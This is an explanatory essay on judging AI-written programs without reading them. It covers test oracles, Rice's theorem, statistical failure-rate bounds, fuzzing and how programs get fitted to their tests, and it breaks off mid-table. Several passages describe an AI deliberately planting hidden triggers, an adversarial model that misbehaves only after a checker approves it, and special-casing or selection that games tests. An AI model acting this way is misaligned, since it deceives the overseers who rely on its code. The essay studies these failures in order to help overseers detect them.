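# Judging AI-written programs on untested inputs without reading their code

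## What it means to judge a program on inputs nobody has tested

Judging a program on untested inputs means using evidence about part of its behaviour to decide whether to rely on the rest. This is an old problem in software engineering, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems write more programs than anyone can read. The people who receive such a program run it on inputs whose right answers they know, then use it on inputs whose right answers they do not. The overseer is the person or organisation that must decide whether to rely on the program.

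The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a small example of the difficulty in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has never meant addition but another function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

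Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus. The two functions differ on 68 and 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. The sceptic could make the same argument with infinitely many other functions.

Kripke asked what fact could make it true that the person meant addition. His sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full access to every fact about past use, so most commentators read the puzzle as one about meaning, not the limits of knowledge. With a program, the problem is only the limits of knowledge. There is a fact about whether the program returns 125, 5 or something else on 68 and 57, but the overseer does not know it yet. Kripke argued that the simplicity of addition cannot be what makes "plus" mean addition. Because the overseer's problem is one of knowledge, simplicity might still help as evidence about which program the overseer has been given.

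Many different functions can pass the same tests. Suppose a program is supposed to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and it has passed tests on all 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. That leaves 6,751 of the 10,000 possible pairs untested. Even if every output must be a whole number from 0 to 198, each untested pair could still get any of 199 answers, so 199^6751 functions fit the tests. That number has more than 15,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition. This doesn't mean the program is probably wrong, since nobody writing an adder picks a function at random. But the tests support the belief that the program adds only if the overseer also assumes something about the program, for instance that it handles all two-digit numbers by one procedure. Methods for judging programs differ largely in which assumption they need and how well anyone can defend it.

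### Programs, oracles and ranges

Here, a program is any artefact that maps inputs to outputs, whether source code or a trained neural network. Its function is that mapping, so two programs built in different ways can have the same function.

Testing a program requires an input, the program's output, and a way to decide whether that output is right. Software engineers call this last part the oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return "true" for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the tester needs some way of knowing that 1900 was not a leap year to confirm that the output is correct. For most real programs, the right answers are not known in advance and take a lot of work to find, which is called the "oracle problem".

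Mughal and Bilal's review sorts 83 studies of oracles that involve large language models by what would justify an oracle's verdict. An oracle that treats the existing code as correct will catch later changes to the code but miss any bug already there. A specification, which is an explicit statement of what the program must do, is a stronger justification. A formal specification is one that a machine can check. Just over half of the studies use oracles that need no specification. These oracles work where nobody has written one, but anyone who disputes a verdict has less to check it against.

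The tested range is the set of inputs on which someone has run the program and compared its output with a right answer. Running the program is not enough, because people can use it on an input for years without finding out whether the output was correct. The evaluable range is wider and includes every input on which someone could judge the output reliably and safely, whether or not anyone has.

### Why an input may be untested

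Some inputs are in the evaluable range but haven't been tested yet, such as the year 2100 for the leap-year function. The only obstacle is the effort of testing them, so the overseer can always become more certain by testing more. These inputs also give her the only direct way to check a method for predicting whether a program will behave well outside its tests. She can hold back part of the evaluable range, use the method to predict how the program will behave there, and then run the program on those inputs to see whether the predictions were right.

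For other inputs, the program runs without trouble but nobody knows the right answer. A long-range forecast, for instance, can't be checked until the date arrives, by which time people may have acted on it. Testers can instead check that the output meets a condition any right output must meet, compare the outputs of two related runs, or run a second program that ought to agree. These checks can expose an error, but a program that passes them may still be wrong, and much depends on which check the tester thought of. Swapping the two numbers given to an adder should leave the answer unchanged, and quus passes that test for all inputs. Raising one of the numbers by 1 should also raise the answer by 1, and quus fails that test as soon as a number reaches 57.

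On the remaining inputs, running the program or checking whether its output was right would itself do harm. For example, a program might produce instructions for building a machine, and the only conclusive test might be to build it. Running more tests or waiting longer does not help with these inputs.

### Barstad's problem and the human-answer predictor

Tor Økland Barstad, who writes on AI alignment, put the problem in a general form in 2023. The aim is to verify specialised functions, programs for one narrow task, that come from an AI system nobody trusts. Humans should not have to look at the source code, and they cannot safely and reliably score the output over the full range of inputs. An earlier post of his, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, had still hoped for programs that people could interpret. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly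 human-level ability or better.)

Barstad assumes that there are AI systems that act to maximise a score, that people can test some range of inputs, and that some at least fairly general method of computing the wanted output exists. The problem would be hopeless without such a method, because if the right answers had nothing in common, as with a list of random numbers, success on some inputs would carry no information about the others. He proposes looking for requirements so strict that all the programs meeting them give the same answers.

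Barstad's main example is a program that predicts how a person would answer a question. Much of its behaviour is easy to check by putting ordinary questions to real people or using records of questions people have already answered. But Barstad wants the program to predict how people would judge arguments written by a very capable AI system, without showing them the arguments, which might persuade by manipulation. The program's output, a predicted "yes" or "no", is harmless, but using the oracle to learn the right answer is dangerous because it exposes a person to the text. Barstad allows that some experiments would be less dangerous than others, such as those using volunteers who are cut off from the outside world for a time and have no part in operating the AI system. That would move a few inputs into the evaluable range, though he doesn't suggest it would cover them all.

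Some programs already predict human choices, such as Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the choices people made in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024) tests it on human data held out of training. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the model gives more probability to what people actually chose. Specialised models of single tasks averaged 0.56, and Centaur scored 0.13 lower.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports weaker results for Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a task outside its fine-tuning set in which people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. A model made for that task predicted people's behavior better than Centaur did. When Centaur played the game itself, it was less accurate than people and stuck to outdated rules far more often. One task gives little evidence of how often such failures occur, but this one shows that good scores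 on held-out data need not carry over to a new kind of question.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more favourable. Its experiments used a variant of a task from Centaur's training, close to the training data but not in it, and the simulations were useful there. It still lists distance from the training data as one of the conditions under which researchers should go back to human participants. That advice is sound for psychologists but doesn't help Barstad's predictor, because the distant inputs are exactly the ones on which nobody should consult a human.

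### Why reading the program is not enough

Reading a large program, the obvious alternative to testing it, takes a long time. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader needs 5,000 hours for a million lines, or about two and a half working years. The reader can also follow each part of the program and still not foresee how the parts behave together. A commenter on Barstad's earlier post wrote that an AI system could also write code that looks as if it does one thing but does another. In that case, a careful reader may be just as wrong as a careless one but more confident.

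You can learn even less by reading the code of a trained neural network. Llama 3.1-70B, one of the models researchers compared with Centaur, contains about 70 billion numbers set by training. The code that multiplies and adds them is short and clear, but it would be much the same if the network had learned something else.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can read any program it is given and always decide correctly whether the program has a certain kind of property. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's function, such as "returns the sum of its inputs", as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

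To prove this, suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it computes addition. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T. Given x and y, T first runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns x + y. T computes addition if A stops on i, but never returns anything if A runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether A stops on i. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

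*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same result for AI models by describing an adversarial model that runs a copy of the checker on the model's own code. The adversarial model behaves like an ordinary model on most inputs, but if the checker approves it, it gives a bad output on at least one input.

Quus shows what someone cannot conclude from outputs alone, whereas Rice's theorem applies even to a checker that has the complete code. The theorem rules out a checker that decides correctly for every program, but an overseer has only one program to judge, and many particular programs are easy to decide. A checker can also stay correct by sometimes answering "cannot tell", or the overseer can refuse any program that arrives without a proof. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length.

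Correctness is also decidable in principle for a program that always stops and takes inputs of fixed size, because one can test every input. Melo and colleagues point out that a network whose input is L bits long has 2^L possible inputs. For an adder of two 64-bit numbers that is 2^128, and testing them all at a billion a second would take around 10^22 years. They suggest about 2^80 possibilities as a tractable limit. Testing every input also requires an oracle for each one, so even a computer of unlimited speed would not be enough where nobody knows the right answers or can safely find them out.

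Writers disagree about how much the theorem says about AI. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that nobody can build an AI system that is both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. The argument relies on systems that keep rewriting themselves, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may be impractical. Melo and colleagues more usefully recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained, so the impossibility does not automatically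 follow. This dispute matters little to an overseer with one finished program. Rice's theorem applies equally to payroll software, which people have some reason to rely on.

### Honest error and hidden failure

A leap-year program that checks only whether the year divides by 4 is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, but wrong for 1900 and 2100. If its author forgot the rule about centuries, this is an honest error. If the author knew the rule and wanted the program to give the wrong answer for 2100, it is a hidden failure, and 2100 is a hidden trigger, meaning a rare input or pattern on which a program behaves wrongly by design. The program computes the same function in both cases, so no test of its outputs can distinguish them.

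Honest mistakes and hidden failures differ in how the failing inputs relate to the tests. Someone who makes an honest mistake does not choose where it falls based on the tests. Such mistakes tend to occur where the task is hard or the rule obscure, so a tester who knows calendars will try the century years first. Someone who hides a failure can choose an input that no tester would think of, such as the year 48,731. Assuming that a program treats all ordinary years alike is reasonable when the concern is forgetfulness, but a deliberate author can exploit that assumption. Comparing two programs can also fail, because authors who work separately may share a misunderstanding and those who cooperate can agree on a wrong answer in advance.

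There is also a case in between, which involves no plan. Developers who train a system keep the versions that score well, so behaviour that never affects the score has no effect on which version they keep. A commenter in the discussion under *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* makes the related point that this kind of training selects for systems that look as if they do what people want. Some of these systems will do it, while others will have learned something else that matches it on every input that affected the score.

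An overseer rarely knows which of these cases she has. She can reasonably start by assuming that any errors are honest mistakes if the author is a colleague with nothing to gain from a failure. But if the author is an AI system whose aims nobody has established, she needs evidence for that assumption. Passed tests cannot provide it, because a program with a trigger that the tests miss would pass them too.

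## What random testing lets one infer

If the overseer draws her test inputs at random, passed tests are evidence about inputs she has not tried. Suppose she tests the two-digit adder on pairs drawn with equal probability from all 10,000. Quus is wrong on 6,751 of them, so it passes one such test with probability 0.3249 and three in a row with probability about 0.03. The earlier tests, in which both numbers were below 57, could never have exposed it. Random testing requires the assumption that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but not that the program handles all two-digit numbers by one procedure.

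### The 3/n bound

Let p be the program's failure rate, the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A single random test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is tiny for some value of p, a clean run is strong evidence against that value. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

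(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A program with a failure rate above 3/n has a 95% or higher chance of failing at least once in n random tests. After 300 tests without a failure, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The formula doesn't depend on the program's length or the number of possible inputs, so it applies equally to a ten-line function and a neural network with 70 billion parameters.

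The 95% is how often this procedure would catch a program worse than the bound, not the probability that this particular program is better than the bound. To calculate that probability, one has to state how likely each failure rate seemed before testing and then update on the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do this for an observer who starts out in a special kind of complete ignorance. After a time t0 without failure, this observer gives the program a probability of t0/(t0 + t) of lasting a further time t. That means an even chance of lasting another t0 and a 95% chance of lasting another t0/19. If we count tests instead of hours, 200,000 clean tests give an even chance of no failure in the next 200,000 uses and a 95% chance of none in about the next 10,500.

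The 3/n bound also assumes that the program does not change, that the tests are independent and that the oracle notices every failure. If the oracle notices only a fraction c of failures, the bound rises to 3/(cn). Independence can fail when a program keeps data from one run to the next, because an early input can then affect a later answer. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor who has seen no failures need not assume independence if she includes her doubts about it in a conservative calculation.

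### Claude's C Compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 copies of its model Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the copies of Claude kept revising the compiler to pass tests of this kind.

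Claude's C Compiler did worse on random tests. Csmith and YARPGen are tools that write random C programs for testing compilers. According to results posted on GitHub, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, silently producing machine code that did the wrong thing. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are roughly 8 to 22% for Csmith and 2 to 11% for YARPGen.

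John Regehr, whose research group made both generators, then tested the compiler in a loop with programs generated by YARPGen. YARPGen also computes what each program should print, which provides the right answer to check against. Each time the compiler failed, Regehr (2026) shrank the failing program to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to fix the bug. Nearly all the bugs involved the size or sign of whole numbers, such as treating a 32-bit unsigned number as a signed one. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen tests found no miscompilation. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith tests, using other compilers as the reference for the right answer, and again found none.

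With n = 200,000, the bound is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%, which is about one generated program in 67,000. It applies to each generator separately.

The YARPGen result needs a small correction because Regehr used that generator to find the bugs and repeated the testing until a run came out clean. Each new version was another chance for a faulty compiler to pass by luck. If there were 12 versions (the original and one after each fix), the probability that any version with a failure rate above p would pass is at most 12(1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.5/n, or 0.0027%. Regehr doesn't say how many versions there were, and Codex made at least one bad change that he threw away, but even 1,000 versions would raise the bound only to about 10/n.

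The Csmith result does not need this correction, since Regehr did not use Csmith to find any of the 11 bugs and the first full run on the repaired compiler was clean. The compiler's failure rate on Csmith programs fell from about 14% to below 0.0015% because of fixes prompted by a different generator. A few shared mistakes must therefore have caused nearly all the failures, and Codex's fixes removed those mistakes instead of patching individual tests. Regehr writes that this outcome was far from certain, because the compiler could have been hopelessly specialised for its original tests. However, the two generators come from the same research group, so they may miss some of the same bugs.

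Regehr did not read the compiler and says he doesn't know whether the fixes are good in any sense beyond seeming to work. The bound holds anyway, but it is a rate per generated program and can't be converted into a rate per line of code or per real project. It also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a hidden trigger that appeared in one in a million programs from either generator would have had a 67% chance of going unnoticed through both nights.

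### When the inputs in use differ from those tested

Let P(x) be the probability that a test draws the input x, and Q(x) the probability that x comes up in use. The failure rate in use is the sum of Q(x) over the inputs on which the program fails. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in the tests, then Q(x) ≤ w·P(x) for every x, so the failure rate in use is at most w·p, where p is the probability that a random test fails. The bound after n clean tests becomes 3w/n. With w = 50, Regehr's 0.0015% would become 0.075%.

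The overseer can work out w for a two-digit adder if she knows which sums people will ask for. For a C compiler, nobody knows w, and it is probably enormous, because a random generator has almost no chance of producing any particular program that people write.

A person who knows about a hidden trigger can make w as large as possible. Suppose a leap-year function is wrong only for the year 48,731, and the test years are drawn uniformly at random from 1 to 100,000. The failure rate is 0.001%, and 10,000 random tests will miss the trigger about 90% of the time. But someone who knows the trigger can enter it and get a wrong answer every time. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence that the function will work for ordinary users, who rarely need that year, but not that it will withstand an attacker.

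If people use inputs that the tests could never have drawn, P(x) is zero for those inputs and no value of w is large enough. The tests put no bound on the failure rate for those inputs. If the overseer knows that they make up a share s of all use, she can still bound the overall failure rate by w·p + s, which is useful only if s is small.

A compiler is supposed to reject invalid programs, but Csmith and YARPGen try to generate only valid ones, so a compiler that never rejected anything could pass all their tests. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* found that Claude's C Compiler accepts many invalid programs, including programs that do arithmetic on variables that are not numbers or declare the same name twice in one place.

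*CSMITHEDGE* (Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson) reports that in 2019 Regehr ran a million tests from Csmith, a random program generator, overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler, and found no crashes or miscompilations. By the 3/n rule, LLVM's failure rate on Csmith programs was below 0.0003%. Yet YARPGen, another random program generator, found many bugs in mainstream compilers that Csmith could not.

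Part of the reason is that Csmith puts a safety check around every arithmetic operation that might have undefined results, and these checks can prevent some compiler optimisations from ever applying. Even-Mendoza and her colleagues made a version of Csmith that leaves out some of the checks. It found seven previously unknown miscompilation bugs in three major compilers. Intensive testing with ordinary Csmith had missed all seven. The compilers were reliable on the programs that ordinary Csmith generates, and the remaining bugs affected other programs.

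Engineers have tried to apply test results to new conditions of use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate a bound for a system whose different kinds of input occur in different proportions than in the tests. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, adjusts a reliability bound according to how much more often each segment of the code runs in the new setting. A tool can count these runs without anyone understanding the code. But the method is unlikely to help with a neural network, which typically runs the same few operations whatever the input.

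### Estimating how much behaviour is still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzers, tools that generate and run huge numbers of test inputs. Each input is like one insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's branches.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 random inputs and sees 40 different paths, six of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input takes a new path is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. Any of the 1,000 inputs could have come last, and only the six whose paths occurred once would have taken a new path in that position. The next input should therefore have about a 6 in 1,000 chance of taking a new path.

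Chao1, a formula from ecology, estimates the number of unseen paths at about f1²/(2·f2), where f1 is the number of paths seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. If six of the 40 paths had occurred once and three had occurred twice, the estimate would be 36/6 = 6 unseen paths, for a total of 46.

Böhme tried this with the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the probability of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the probability had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. AFL found no crashes. Because Böhme counts every crash as belonging to a new species, this probability is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes the first crash.

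If AFL's inputs were independent draws, the 3/n rule would give a bound on the probability of a crash that is about 30 times lower, at 2.4 in 100 million. But the tester can also use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much of the program's behaviour she has yet to see and whether further testing is worth the time. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths.

AFL does not draw its inputs independently. It makes new inputs by altering old ones, and favours those that have reached new parts of the program. Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as testing went on, but they could still be wrong. Ten minutes into the run, AFL was forecast to have reached 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteen-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%. Researchers have not settled how far to trust such estimators, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage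 Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test their reliability. Böhme also notes that all the claims apply only to inputs AFL can generate.

A program can be wrong even after a tester has seen every path through it. The leap-year function that checks only whether the year divides by 4 has two paths, and a tester will see both after trying a few random years. The estimated probability of a new path is then zero, although the function is wrong for three years in every 400. This problem doesn't arise for the crashes Böhme considers, because a crash is visible whatever path the input took.

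Böhme's main hypothesis is that rare behaviours already seen carry almost all the information about those still unseen. This is reasonable for a large program that has grown in the ordinary way, with many branches of varying rarity. But an author who adds a hidden trigger to a simple function, such as a single branch for the year 48,731, creates one very rare path and no moderately rare ones. After 10,000 random years, every path the tester has seen will probably have occurred many times, so the estimated probability of an unseen path will be zero. That is off by only 0.001 percentage points, but it doesn't help the tester find the trigger.

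### Forecasting failures rarer than any in the tests

Each test discussed so far either passes or fails. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same question, so each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Even if two questions have produced only good answers, one may be much more likely than the other to produce a bad one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

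Their method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. For each test question, measure the probability q that the model gives the bad answer.
2. Convert q to a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. For many distributions, the points at this end lie close to a straight line.
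4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest score among n questions.

On this line, −log q for the worst question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets the bad answer with probability one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 with probability one in a thousand. That halves −log q, which is the same as taking the square root of q, so the forecast is about 3% for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 18% for the worst of 100,000. A model that looked safe in a small test could therefore fail often on the worst question it meets in wide use.

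To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get a model to explain how to make the substance. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with the actual worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000.

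The extreme-value method's average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Even 34% is high for a forecast used as a safety limit, because underestimating the risk can lead people to release a dangerous model.

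Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the questions in use differ from the test questions, so the previous discussion of changed inputs applies here too. They also tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of questions they started with.

The method needs a measurable quantity that grows gradually towards failure. A compiler that is simply right or wrong on each program doesn't provide one. If a leap-year function fails only for the year 48,731, q is zero for every other year, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Some ordinary programs do have such a quantity. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies similar statistics to these programs, and whether they beat other estimators depended on the program.

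### Failure rates that testing cannot establish

Some software has to be far more reliable than any of these numbers. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a program's failure rate is at most one per billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior knowledge of the program's reliability needs a billion failure-free hours just to have even odds that the next billion will also be failure-free.

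In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reach the same conclusion for flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would fail about once in ten billion hours. They calculate that one copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

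This is so hard because there are so many inputs. A flight-control system receives about ten a second, and a failure on any of them may be a disaster. Butler and Finelli show that 16 days of testing, at a tenth of a second per test, could establish the same reliability for a system that receives only one input a month.

In general, tests have to far outnumber uses. If people will use a program N times, the chance of at least one failure is at most N·p, so after n clean tests it is below 3N/n. To get this below 5%, the overseer needs 60 tests for every use. A function that people will call 1,000 times needs 60,000 tests, which is easy if a machine can check the answers. Testing at this ratio is infeasible for a function that runs ten times a second in thousands of aircraft.

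A program's repair history does not make up the difference. Engineers have long recorded how a program's failure rate falls as they fix bugs, and used the trend to predict how reliable it will become. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the reliability of flight software, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

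Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing a program improves its reliability more and more slowly, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it makes less difference. In one command and control system, testers took almost 12 times as long to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the bugs caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

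A repair can also introduce a new bug. Carlini saw that bug fixes to Claude's C Compiler often broke things that had worked before. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a repair could make the program. Engineers can only be confident in the repair after running the program for a long time without a failure. Regehr's long runs without a failure came after the last fix, so they are evidence about the repaired compiler and don't depend on any trend.

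Computers have become much faster since 1993, so more testing is now possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but note that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the equipment running the tests can be trusted. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oracle approves every answer, no number of passed tests will reduce that doubt, because such an oracle would pass every test anyway. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

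The overseer must rely on what she already has reason to believe for any confidence that testing cannot provide. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 example, someone wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand hours. She can reach that conclusion only if she more or less believed it before the tests began.

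## Programs built to pass their tests

The 3/n bound holds only if nobody used the tests to write or choose the program. Suppose an overseer tests a leap-year function on 300 random years, but its author has already seen the list. The author could store the 300 right answers in a table and return "false" for every other year. The function would pass every test, so the bound would put its failure rate below 1%. But it would be wrong on every leap year outside the table, about 24% of all years.

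A program can become fitted to its tests without anyone being dishonest. A developer who changes the code whenever a test fails, and stops once every test passes, fixes the mistakes the tests expose and leaves the others. Training does the same thing automatically. Claude's C Compiler was revised this way many times, and it did much worse on random programs than on the test suites.

Special-casing is more deliberate. The code checks for a test's input and returns the expected answer, as the table of 300 years does. An AI system can also write many candidate programs without seeing the tests, and someone can then keep one that passes. Even if every candidate is an honest attempt to solve the problem, this selection favours programs that happen to be right on the tested inputs.

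### Keeping the best of many candidates

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 tasks, each with 30 random tests. On 50 easy tasks, each candidate program has an 80% chance of being correct, and the tests catch every wrong one. On 50 hard tasks, the system never writes a correct program, and each candidate fails on its own random tenth of the inputs. Such a candidate passes all 30 tests with probability 0.9^30, or about 4.2%. The system keeps trying until a candidate passes or it reaches its attempt limit.

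| Candidates allowed per task | Tasks passed | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 68 | 50 | 18 | 26% |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 49 | 50% |

The score rises from 42 to 99, but the number of correct programs rises only from 40 to 50. The easy tasks are finished after a few attempts, so nearly all later attempts go to tasks on which only a wrong program can pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same pattern in experiments with language models and human-written tests. If a wrong program does enough harm compared with the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts is zero.

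If an overseer knows how many candidates there were, and none of their authors used the tests, she can correct for selection as for the repeated versions of Claude's C Compiler. With k candidates and n tests, the bound becomes about (3 + ln k)/n. For 100 candidates and 30 tests, the bound rises from 10% to 25%, and she would need 76 tests to bring it back to 10%.

This correction takes little effort, but it doesn't work for a program whose author has seen the tests. The author can then choose from all the programs that pass them, and there are a huge number of these even for a two-digit adder.

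Extra tests help only if they can expose the candidates' mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave a model a task description with a false premise, then had it choose among 64 candidate programs using tests it had written itself. On one benchmark, going from 5 to 30 tests hardly reduced the number of wrong choices.

### How often passing programs fail on further inputs

HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks that researchers have long used to score language models, has fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added 81 times as many tests. They had ChatGPT propose difficult inputs, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution. Across 14 models, the pass rate fell by 15.1% on average.

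One program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The original tests were too simple to expose this. The extra tests are not a perfect check on correctness either, since Liu and colleagues found errors in several of HumanEval's reference solutions.

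Programs for harder tasks fail more often. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. They built a new set of tests, HardTests, for 26,600 problems from programming contests. To create some of the inputs, they asked a model to describe flawed solutions and then write code that generates inputs on which those solutions would fail. They got the expected outputs from programs that people wrote for the contests.

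To find out which programs were correct, He and colleagues used the contests' official tests or submitted the programs to the contest websites. For the hardest problems, the table shows what share of the programs that passed each set of tests, HardTests or the older TACO, were correct.

| Author of the programs | Correct among those passing TACO | Correct among those passing HardTests |
|---|---|---|
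| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 82% |
| People | 62% | 64% |

On the easiest problems, TACO's figure was above 92% for all four groups. What a pass means therefore depends heavily on who wrote the program and how hard the task was. A weaker author submits more wrong programs, so even if the tests catch the same fraction of them, a larger share of the programs that pass will be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds on three benchmarks that a model's accuracy correlates with how often its wrong programs pass.

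Many of the wrong programs gave right answers but took too long. Running out of time accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs, compared with 14.9% of people's. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple method is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but very slow on a tree that forms a single long chain, which random tests almost never produce.

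Weak tests also affect the models trained on them. He et al. trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same 5,000 or so problems, rewarding each program that passed all its tests. One copy used TACO's tests and the other used HardTests. On 105 new problems, the original model solved 59 within ten attempts, the TACO copy 60 and the HardTests copy 68. With a single attempt, the three differed by only about one to three problems, so the evidence from this one small model is modest.

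Larger programs can also pass their tests and still be wrong. In SWE-bench, a model writes patches (changes to existing code) to resolve real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch passes if the changed code passes the tests that came with the human developers' fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of passing patches are wrong. Half of the wrong patches confirmed by hand would also have passed all the project's other tests.

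The true share could be higher than this estimate, which is based on counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Of 877 passing patches, 260 behaved differently from the human fix on some input. The researchers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide on the other 51. If all 51 were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. In an experiment the paper cites, 50 of 229 patches in one group and 58 of 176 in another failed a hidden evaluation after passing tests generated for the task.

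*SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 patches that passed SWE-bench's original tests but failed stronger ones. The logic was wrong in 47 of them, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed less common ones.

### What models do with the tests they see

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models 148 hard Python tasks, each in five versions. One version had only a description, and the other four added all or half of the tests, with or without an instruction not to use them. The table shows how often a single attempt passed all the tests.

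| What the model received | Phi-4 | Range over five models |
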